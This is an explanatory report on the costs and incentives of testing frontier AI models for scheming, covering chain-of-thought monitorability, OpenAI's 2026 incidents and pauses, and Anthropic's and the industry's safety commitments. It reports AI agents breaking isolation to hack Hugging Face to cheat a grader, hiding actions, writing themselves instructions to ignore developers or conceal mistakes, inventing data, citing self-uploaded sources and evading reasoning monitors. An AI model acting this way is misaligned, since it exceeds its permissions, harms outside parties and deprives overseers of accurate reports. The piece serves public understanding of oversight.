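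One way to measure this is to ask a model to reason under a constraint, such as avoiding certain words, and see whether it can. A model that can shape its reasoning on request may also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* described most models' inability to do this as reassuring. Six months later, Astra managed it in 60.9 per cent of cases with reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. When researchers told Astra to think about anything except a quiz question, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, and still answered the question correctly.

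OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. In the company's tests, a monitor model tries to work out what another model has done by reading its reasoning. Astra's reasoning was often short or nearly empty and left out the evidence the monitor needed, although most of the difference from Sol disappeared when Astra wrote more. Astra could also do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning.

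OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a hard task inside innocent text, so complicated misconduct should still leave traces. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage secretly, a specialised monitor with access to the model's actions and reasoning caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI's regular monitoring did less well, and sometimes gave the sabotage too low a priority to alert the security team.

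A monitor can perform worse when it sees more of a model's reasoning. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on a UK AI Security Institute simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's account does not explain why. A monitor that reads a plausible justification may excuse an action it would otherwise have flagged.

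The trend seems likely to continue. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's own summary, which says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Drawing on the UK institute's testing of new models, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

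### What a search costs

**Staff.** Six people spent several full days reading the models' reasoning to check the cases for the 2025 study. A language model could have done this faster, but Hobbhahn's team wanted results that did not depend on trusting another model. People also had to design the scenarios and make sure that they worked. For the training tasks, the team told one agent to be scrupulously honest and another to cheat, then checked that each got the score it deserved. A few specialists can do this work.

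**Computing.** Rare behaviour takes many runs to find. If a model falsifies data in 0.17 per cent of runs, as Astra did in Apollo's task, a test of 100 runs has an 84 per cent chance of missing it. A tester would need about 1,760 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. So the better a model behaves, the more computing it takes to measure its remaining bad behaviour. OpenAI also gives large amounts of computing to auditing agents, which search other models for faults. According to Infobae, these agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. Monitoring also takes computing after release. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's outside use that involves tools, such as running programs, and acknowledges a "significant compute cost".

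Outside testers told Axios that they were getting far less time before a release, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Apollo similarly had only three days with Astra, with readable reasoning on two of them. A short window limits both the number of runs and the time to read them. At the pace of the 2025 study, six people could have spent Apollo's whole window reading, leaving no time to design new tests for what they found.

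**Access for outsiders.** A developer that lets others test a model gives up some computing capacity, some secrecy and control over what they find. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection with a usage cap, so they run out of capacity before they can finish a large evaluation. Apollo never had access to Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5. For a time, OpenAI also asked the UK institute to process Astra's full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. According to Exame, the institute said that this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at the AI evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with a company because access is voluntary. He saw the short periods of access and limited connections as consequences of this. A developer could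 remove most of these limits at little expense.

Keeping a model's reasoning informative may mean giving up speed or ability. Inc. Russia reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model reasoning at length can sometimes match a larger one reasoning briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing for the same result. A company that answers millions of requests pays for the extra computing on each one, and its customers wait longer.

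Some methods of building better models may make them harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better initial training and some design changes let a model do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. These are indirect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, and a model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use that control to deceive. But if the findings hold, a developer that wanted to keep its models easy to monitor might have to give up some methods that make them more capable.

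It is unclear how much of Astra's decline came from choices of this kind. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the model, doubts OpenAI's claim that a new technique called recurrent depth contributed little or nothing to the decline. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond some limit unless it finds another way to show that its models are aligned. If a competitor accepts a larger decline in exchange for a faster model, keeping to that limit will become more expensive for OpenAI.

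### Why delay matters more than money

Delaying a release for testing might cost a developer more than the testing itself, as a rough calculation with invented figures illustrates. Suppose ten specialists work on a test for three weeks at 2,000 dollars a day each, and computing costs a million dollars, for a total of 1.3 million. If the new model would bring in an extra billion dollars a year, a three-week delay postpones about 58 million dollars in sales. Most of those customers may buy later, but if a tenth of the sales go permanently to a rival, the developer loses 5.8 million dollars, more than four times the cost of the testing. Under these assumptions, the delay costs more than the testing if the model would bring in more than about 225 million dollars a year.

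Prices for other kinds of testing do not change this comparison much. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder test of hacking skill would require him to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at 50,000 to 100,000 dollars each. Twenty would cost one to two million dollars, which is a serious obstacle for a small evaluator but less than the developer in the example loses through delay. A test for scheming does not need such purchases.

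A subsidy that paid the whole 1.3 million dollars would therefore leave the developer with most of its reason to skip the test. It could help outside evaluators hire people and buy computing, and the extra computing would save time because more computers can complete more runs in a day. But it would not give evaluators access to the model or its reasoning, and it would not help much where models recognise the tests.

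Testing earlier would reduce the delay. Hobbhahn argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a capable misaligned model could do harm inside the company before launch. These tests need not delay the launch unless they find a problem. The finished model would still need a check, since the 2025 experiment showed that further training can change a model's behaviour, but that check could be shorter. OpenAI already requires Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company.

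Over several years, readable reasoning could become more expensive than delay. If a company spends a billion dollars a year on answering requests, a 10 per cent increase from more readable reasoning would cost it 100 million dollars a year. That figure is also invented, and the real one could be much smaller. But the cost recurs, and a rival that avoids it can charge less or answer faster for as long as both models are on sale.

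Public money would probably achieve more if it paid for better methods. A developer that invents a test which models cannot easily recognise bears the full cost, while its rivals share the benefit. Hobbhahn wants research into which training conditions produce scheming, so that a developer could check a training task before using it. He told 80,000 Hours that the best time for a large programme of this kind was now, because the opportunity to study scheming might be closing. Better methods would still take time to apply, and a company could launch first by testing for less time than its rivals. A minimum testing period for every developer would prevent that.

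## OpenAI's incidents, pauses and cancelled release in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI twice interrupted the training of its most capable models and cancelled one planned release, although no law required it to. It acted only after its own agents had broken into another company's systems, and its replacement for the cancelled model went on sale seven weeks later. These decisions therefore seem to be limited evidence that companies will sometimes slow down alone even when, as in the worked example, doing so loses them money.

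### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. The agents got around both restrictions, exchanged messages, divided up the work, and from 9 July searched other companies' systems for help with their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then gained full control of a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. Most of this activity came from a research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release.

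Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company linked its agents to the intrusion the next day and admitted its involvement on 21 July.

The agents were mostly trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they had got it, so they carried on. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, and the intrusion didn't raise the agents' scores.

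This makes the episode mainly reward hacking. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they were probably exceeding their instructions but went ahead anyway, while others refused to take part. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that the agent tried to hide its actions, which would make that part of its conduct scheming in the broad sense. But the agents' written reasoning was often frank, so a monitor could detect their conduct much more easily than that of a model that leaves incriminating thoughts out of its written reasoning.

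OpenAI already used monitors that read such reasoning on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests. It says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That claim is about the system as of late August, after OpenAI had used the incident to improve its monitors, so the older version might have done less well. The tests also lacked many of the protections that OpenAI gives customers. The company later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack nearby systems in this test.

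There had been warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents caused an outage, but the people who dealt with it did not know how significant this was. They made repairs and the tests resumed.

Two employees had also written to top executives months before the break-in, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The New York Times saw the messages and reported the exchange in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models would come out on time, and the employees said that no new security measures followed. The exchange is unusually direct evidence that a frontier developer can put a launch date ahead of a safety concern, though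 the account of what happened afterwards comes from unnamed employees.

### The pause in August

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, including part of Astra's training. It used the time to secure its research systems and moved staff to security and alignment work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a larger run for future versions of Astra stayed on hold until 28 August. Some smaller experiments were still paused on 1 September.

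On 10 August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described OpenAI's pause of some work on Astra as perhaps the first public case of a frontier developer slowing a model's development because of its hacking ability. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also gave misalignment as a reason for slowing down. He told the journalist Alex Heath, in a remark that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

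The company also changed its rules to require monitors to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. When staff receive one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects them to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Previously, someone had to make the case for stopping a run.

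OpenAI tested whether Astra would repeat what the agents had done in July. It took the hardest tasks from the same hacking test and placed tempting targets in the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the targets in 56 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement on the fault that had embarrassed the company, but Astra may have recognised the trap, since it often recognises tests and this one was modelled on a famous incident.

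OpenAI released Astra to selected customers on 3 September. That day, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had to be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling when it was not confident enough in safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. He also called for shared standards across the industry.

### The misalignment reports

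On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that OpenAI's agents had been writing to outside websites. The researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such cases. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety researchers were sceptical of a voluntary framework.

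OpenAI published the framework on 16 September. It covers misalignment in training, testing and use, and the company defines misalignment broadly as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a suspected case. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* says that investigators then assess what happened, what they still do not know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to make it public. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a case needs further investigation. If the reviewers, who all work for OpenAI, overrule an employee who thinks a case should be published, the employee can appeal to the company's senior leadership.

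OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, particularly those that involve other organisations, have no fixed deadline. OpenAI may publish an early notice about them, but legal or security obligations can delay the details. The Hugging Face break-in would have counted as a complex case. Some delay is reasonable because a victim may need time to repair its systems before anyone publishes how an attacker got in. But this leaves the most serious cases with no deadline for telling the public.

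OpenAI released six reports with the framework. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, and Constantin (2026), in *Not solved*, describe them:

- During training, an unreleased model from the Astra family added unauthorised instructions to the summaries it wrote for itself during long tasks, including directions to ignore its developers' messages, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
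- GPT-5.6 Sol, also during training, wrote itself instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data.
- An internal model looking for a company's earnings figures used an access key that somebody had exposed online, and made up the figures when it still couldn't find them.
- Unreleased models uploaded material to public file-hosting sites, without asking the user, so that they could cite it as a source.
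- Research models used one of OpenAI's internal software stores as a message board to exchange requests and answers between separate training runs.
- Agents working together on a spreadsheet put it on a public site to share it, although their instructions allowed only local files.

The cases of hiding mistakes and presenting invented figures as real come closest to scheming, because both involve concealment. The shared spreadsheet looks more like agents taking a convenient route to finish the job. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes the case of the uploaded sources, in which a model had worked out the answer to a question about lake sizes. The user wanted a source, so the model uploaded a file of its own and cited it without disclosing where it came from. The answer may well have been right, but the user would have thought it had independent support.

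Some of these cases were old by the time OpenAI published them. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes all six as behaviour observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest upload to October 2025. OpenAI may have noticed that upload only months later, and outsiders learned of it after eleven months. A deadline set in business days will not help much if the company is slow to notice a case.

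OpenAI warns that the reports describe single instances and do not show how often its models misbehave. Readers therefore cannot use them to compare OpenAI with a rival or to tell whether its models are improving. The framework may make OpenAI look worse than a company that searches less for misbehavior and publishes nothing, which adds to the incentive not to search. OpenAI says it wants to agree on more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. Such criteria would reduce this disadvantage if rivals adopted them.

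### The cancelled release and its replacement

Within nine days of publishing the framework, OpenAI had again paused training of its most capable systems. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, attributed the pause to an agent that got past the limits on its internet access during a training run on 20 September. On 17 November, in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), Bloomberg called the pause brief but also reported that training had "only recently" resumed, with the models cut off from the internet. The pause may therefore have lasted between a few weeks and nearly eight weeks.

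On 28 September it became public that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at reporting its work to users. An agent that deliberately exceeds its permissions and then misleads users about its work would fit the broad definition of scheming. In its explanation, OpenAI did not say the model had acted deliberately, and a model can also describe its work badly out of carelessness.

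OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. If GPT-6.1 had been due in October, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an improved Astra. Although OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 permanently, the effect on its business was a delay of weeks.

OpenAI's safety evidence for the replacement is mixed. In the parts of its safety report that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well in most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. But both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which resembles one of the reasons OpenAI gave for holding back GPT-6.1. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, the new model may still be much better than the cancelled GPT-6.1.

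OpenAI also found that the new models had become easier to persuade to comply with forbidden requests, and it adjusted what they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that reaches its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns how much a model could speed up AI development. Mowshowitz credits the company for stating these results plainly, but he argues that only matching the earlier model's alignment scores amounts to a decline, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The new model is also more aware of being tested, so equal scores are somewhat weaker evidence than they were in September.

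### What the restraint cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its response had come "at significant cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give an amount. Its revenue is a starting point for a rough estimate. The Business Times (2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, reported on 13 August that revenue was running at more than 40 billion dollars a year. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, reported almost 70 billion on 29 September, citing unnamed sources. Both figures project recent sales over a whole year, and neither is audited. The difference is large for reports seven weeks apart, and the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing.

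Customers could still use OpenAI's existing models during the pauses, so the company lost at most the extra sales that a better model would have brought in sooner. If a new model added 5 per cent to revenue (an invented figure), it would bring in an extra 2 billion dollars a year on the lower estimate of revenue and 3.5 billion on the higher one, or between about 5.5 and 9.6 million dollars a day.

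| | Possible delay | Cost if revenue is $40 billion | Cost if revenue is $70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| August pause | 14 days | $80 million | $130 million |
| Cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra | 17 to 47 days | $90–260 million | $160–450 million |
| Second pause | up to 53 days | up to $290 million | up to $510 million |

The total is between about $170 million and $1.1 billion, depending mainly on whether the second pause delayed any product. The higher figure is less than 2 per cent of a year's revenue. If a new model added 20 per cent to revenue instead of 5, every figure would be four times as large. The estimate leaves out engineers' time, idle computers and customers who moved to a rival for good. It may also count some days twice, because work on the replacement for GPT-6.1 could have overlapped with the second pause.

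Judging by its own claims for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI does not seem to have lost much ground to competitors. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points in a test of professional work, at 5 per cent of the cost. OpenAI also set its price per unit of text 20 per cent below that of GPT-6 Astra. Competition was evidently still strong enough to push prices down, and that pressure makes a long delay harder for a company to withstand.

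Investors' confidence could matter more than lost sales. Bloomberg reported in November that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of 1.25 trillion dollars and had put off its stock market listing until the following year. One per cent of that valuation is 12.5 billion dollars, more than ten times the highest total in the estimate above. *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (Reuters, 2026) had given a higher target of 1.4 trillion dollars in late September. The difference might reflect the pauses, the incidents behind them or something else. Investors give OpenAI a reason to be careful if they fear another break-in more than a late product, but a reason to hurry if they mainly fear that it will fall behind.

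### Restraint or damage control

On a favourable reading, OpenAI voluntarily gave up revenue over a model's misleading behaviour. The best evidence is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI said it held back because of how the model behaved, not because it had harmed outsiders. Many customers might never have noticed the fault, and a company that cared only about the next quarter's sales could have released the model and corrected it later.

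The less favourable reading is based partly on timing. OpenAI turned down its employees' request for better monitoring when the monitoring would have been cheap. It paused training only after the break-in became public, and promised to report misalignment only after outsiders discovered what its agents had done to the wiki. By the end of August, the state of Alabama was investigating the company. Joshua Saxe, chief technology officer of the AI security firm Abundant Security, told Frenkel and colleagues that OpenAI seemed to have focused more on beating its competitors than on securing its systems.

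OpenAI itself also decided what counted as safe enough, tested its models against that standard and chose when to resume. It brought in outsiders to examine the July break-in. The security company CrowdStrike advised on OpenAI's investigation, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, published their own investigations. But none of them could keep a model off the market. If OpenAI had decided that GPT-6.1 Astra was good enough, its customers would probably never have heard about any doubts.

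A pause in releases does not end a model's use inside the company. OpenAI's staff used the GPT-6.2 models before the public could, under controls similar to those for customers. The research model behind most of the July break-in had never been for sale when it caused the damage, though OpenAI did isolate it afterwards.

The August pause fits the less favourable reading better, but the cancelled release somewhat supports the favourable one. The worked example would also predict both decisions from a company that had raised its estimate of how much it would lose from an accident. A public break-in, an official investigation and nervous investors could all have raised OpenAI's estimate. Scheming that nobody discovers would not raise it, so the events of 2026 may make companies more careful about visible misconduct than about concealed misconduct.

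The episode shows only that OpenAI was willing to lose a few weeks, and perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of a year's revenue, when the leading companies were all under scrutiny. Nobody knows whether it would hold back a model for a year if the fault took that long to fix and a rival was selling a similar one.

### The staff warnings of November

A week after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether their companies could control their unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a widening gap between the models' capabilities and people's ability to control them.

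The sources' main concerns were that reinforcement learning teaches capable models to exploit the grading and get round safeguards, and that models conceal their reasoning. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, which relays the Axios account, some internal models hid how they had reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. In some tests, the systems had become difficult or even impossible to control. One researcher said that if models became much smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

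Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models. Employees also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some feared executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when this was costly. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for a recent model to strengthen its security. In these replies, neither company disputed the claim that some models give their monitors misleading explanations.

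The sources are unnamed, and their accounts include no transcripts or rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often the models deceived anyone. Worried employees may also be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a journalist. Still, two dozen sources at two competing companies are hard to dismiss as disgruntled employees, and they have seen models that outside testers have not. Their accounts also agree with OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra can sometimes evade monitoring.

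If companies kept their best models to themselves, they would give up sales but could still benefit from using the models internally. According to the Axios account, an unreleased Claude model helped a mathematician present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other unsolved problems. A model that can do this can probably help its developer build the next one. The company would have a strong reason to keep using it, while customers and rivals would have even less chance of noticing that it was scheming. All six of OpenAI's September reports concerned unreleased models or training runs, so a rule that applied only when a model went on sale would have come too late for all of them.

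## Anthropic's pledge to pause and the collective agreements that followed

From September 2023 until February 2026, Anthropic had a written promise to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It then replaced that promise with ones that depend largely on what its competitors do. Later in 2026, several leading companies began to talk about slowing down together. This would hurt each company less than slowing down alone, but an agreement between competitors to do so might break American antitrust law.

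### From a pledge to a conditional promise

The pledge was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework for catastrophic risks. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the pledge as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The old policy set out which safeguards each level of capability required, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

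One of the old rules dealt directly with misalignment. Once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

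Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and the company has revised it four times since. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which are stricter. "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally", the company writes of the recommendations in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". An appendix sets out what it will do in three situations:

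| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it can |
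| A competitor has a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, the kind of race in which competition puts the most pressure on safety. The first promise no longer binds Anthropic if it has even one close rival, and the second if even one rival is careless.

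The threshold is also high. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July presumably fell well short of this threshold. A scheming model could therefore do a lot of damage before either promise to delay applied.

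Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances, and the July version adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Neither statement is a promise to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic argues that readers had understood the old policy as unconditional and that making it conditional is a massive change.

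### Why one company's promise is hard to keep

Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem, like the prisoner's dilemma in the worked example. The risk to society depends on what every developer does. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses and the others don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

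A rival also gains the sales that the careful developer gives up. In the worked example, the rival gains 12 in expected sales without making its own model any safer.

Days after Anthropic changed its policy, the US Defense Department stopped using Claude after the company refused to let it use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The refusal did help Anthropic's app rise to the top of Apple's download chart, but those customers were reacting to a public dispute with the government. They would be much less likely to notice that a company had spent an extra month looking for scheming.

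The weakness in Anthropic's argument is that any company can use it. A developer that believes it is more careful than its rivals can conclude that the world is safer if it keeps going. If every leading developer believes this about itself, none stops. The argument also depends on rivals not slowing down in response, but in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a convincing commitment makes them slow down. The old pledge never tested this. Anthropic writes that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while the others carry on, "has not yet arisen". The company withdrew the promise before it had given up very much to keep it.

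### The pressure of public shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company's value reached 2 trillion dollars that day and had settled at around 1.3 trillion by the end of the month, about 35 per cent below the peak. IBTimes UK reports that the shares first fell below their initial offering price on 24 November, in premarket trading. Axios published the warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic staff the same day. The warnings may have contributed to the fall, but investors were selling AI shares generally.

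A stock market listing makes a company feel the effects of its decisions sooner. If the company is worth 1.3 trillion dollars, a 1 per cent fall in its share price reduces that value by 13 billion dollars. Executives might then worry more about how investors will interpret a delay than about the sales it postpones.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. It had also moved the early training of its next model from November to January, which gave it six more weeks to transfer technical staff to safety work and build computing systems that are harder to steal from. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Amodei called the delays costly and said the six-week delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger.

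The shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. So public shareholders do not always punish caution. They may have feared an accident like OpenAI's more than a late product, or been relieved that the delay was only six weeks. One day's trading cannot show how they would react to a year-long delay, or to a second delay while a rival was taking Anthropic's customers.

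The company also slowed down when the old pledge was no longer in force and the new policy did not clearly require it to. This supports Anthropic's claim that it still takes pausing seriously. But it announced the slowdown six days after its employees' fears became public, while it faced growing criticism from AI safety researchers who had once been its allies.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profit against a public purpose. This helps to protect a board that wants to delay a model, but the directors decide how to strike the balance. Being listed may give the company another reason not to look for scheming, because shareholders can sue if it misleads them about a serious problem it knows of. The same risk discourages it from hiding any evidence of scheming it does find.

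### Attempts to slow down together

If slowing down alone would hurt a company too much, the obvious alternative is for all of them to slow down at once. In July 2026, a widely signed letter called "Pacing the Frontier" took up this idea. It was reportedly so noncommittal that the head of an AI company could sign it without changing any plans. No one checks whether signatories follow such a letter, and those who ignore it risk only embarrassment.

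On 12 September, Amodei published an essay with a more concrete plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted developers to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, though not to halt training. He argued that slowing down might buy an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his three steps:

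- Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to the company, similar to an employee's.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported the offer the same day. The embedded evaluators can check whether the company follows its own safety measures, report incidents, and assess a model's alignment during training, according to *Must slow the pace down* (The Tribune, 2026). *'We must slow the pace'* (Financial Express, 2026) reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's evaluators had started work by the end of November.

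The developer holds nearly all the evidence of scheming, and embedded evaluators address this obstacle, one of the main ones to finding it. Amodei conceded that although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator inside the company could read a model's full reasoning and watch its training, where a hidden aim would develop. But a model that recognises tests and leaves incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning can still fool an evaluator who sees everything.

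The evaluators' tasks do not explicitly include looking for deception, although assessing alignment should cover it. Amodei did have deception in mind. According to Ball, he argued that a pause would have been premature in 2023 partly because the models of the time could not deceive anyone. The evaluators are also not tasked with stopping a model. If they find that the company has broken its own rules, they can report it, but any consequence depends on who reads the report. Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it.

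If every developer had such evaluators, the evaluators could also supply the quick, reliable information about rivals that helps firms stop racing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. They could confirm that a rival had stopped a training run or carried out a month of tests, without revealing its technical secrets. Amodei similarly wrote that voluntary standards would work better if permanent evaluators could verify compliance.

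### The White House accord

On 29 September, OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

The signatories agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to make sure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team checks that these controls work, an independent auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure any problems are fixed. None of the four commitments mentions deception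 or concealed aims. A company could interpret "alignment" to include them, but it could also concentrate on hacking, which the accord names.

The auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended". For example, a monitor that reads agents' chain of thought may work as designed and still miss a model that never writes down its real reasons. The auditor could then truthfully report that the control was working. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also points out that companies do not share an auditor or a testing method, so a favourable report on one company may mean much less than one on another.

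A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. The accord does not limit the rate of progress, which was Amodei's second step. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the accord's steps into law later.

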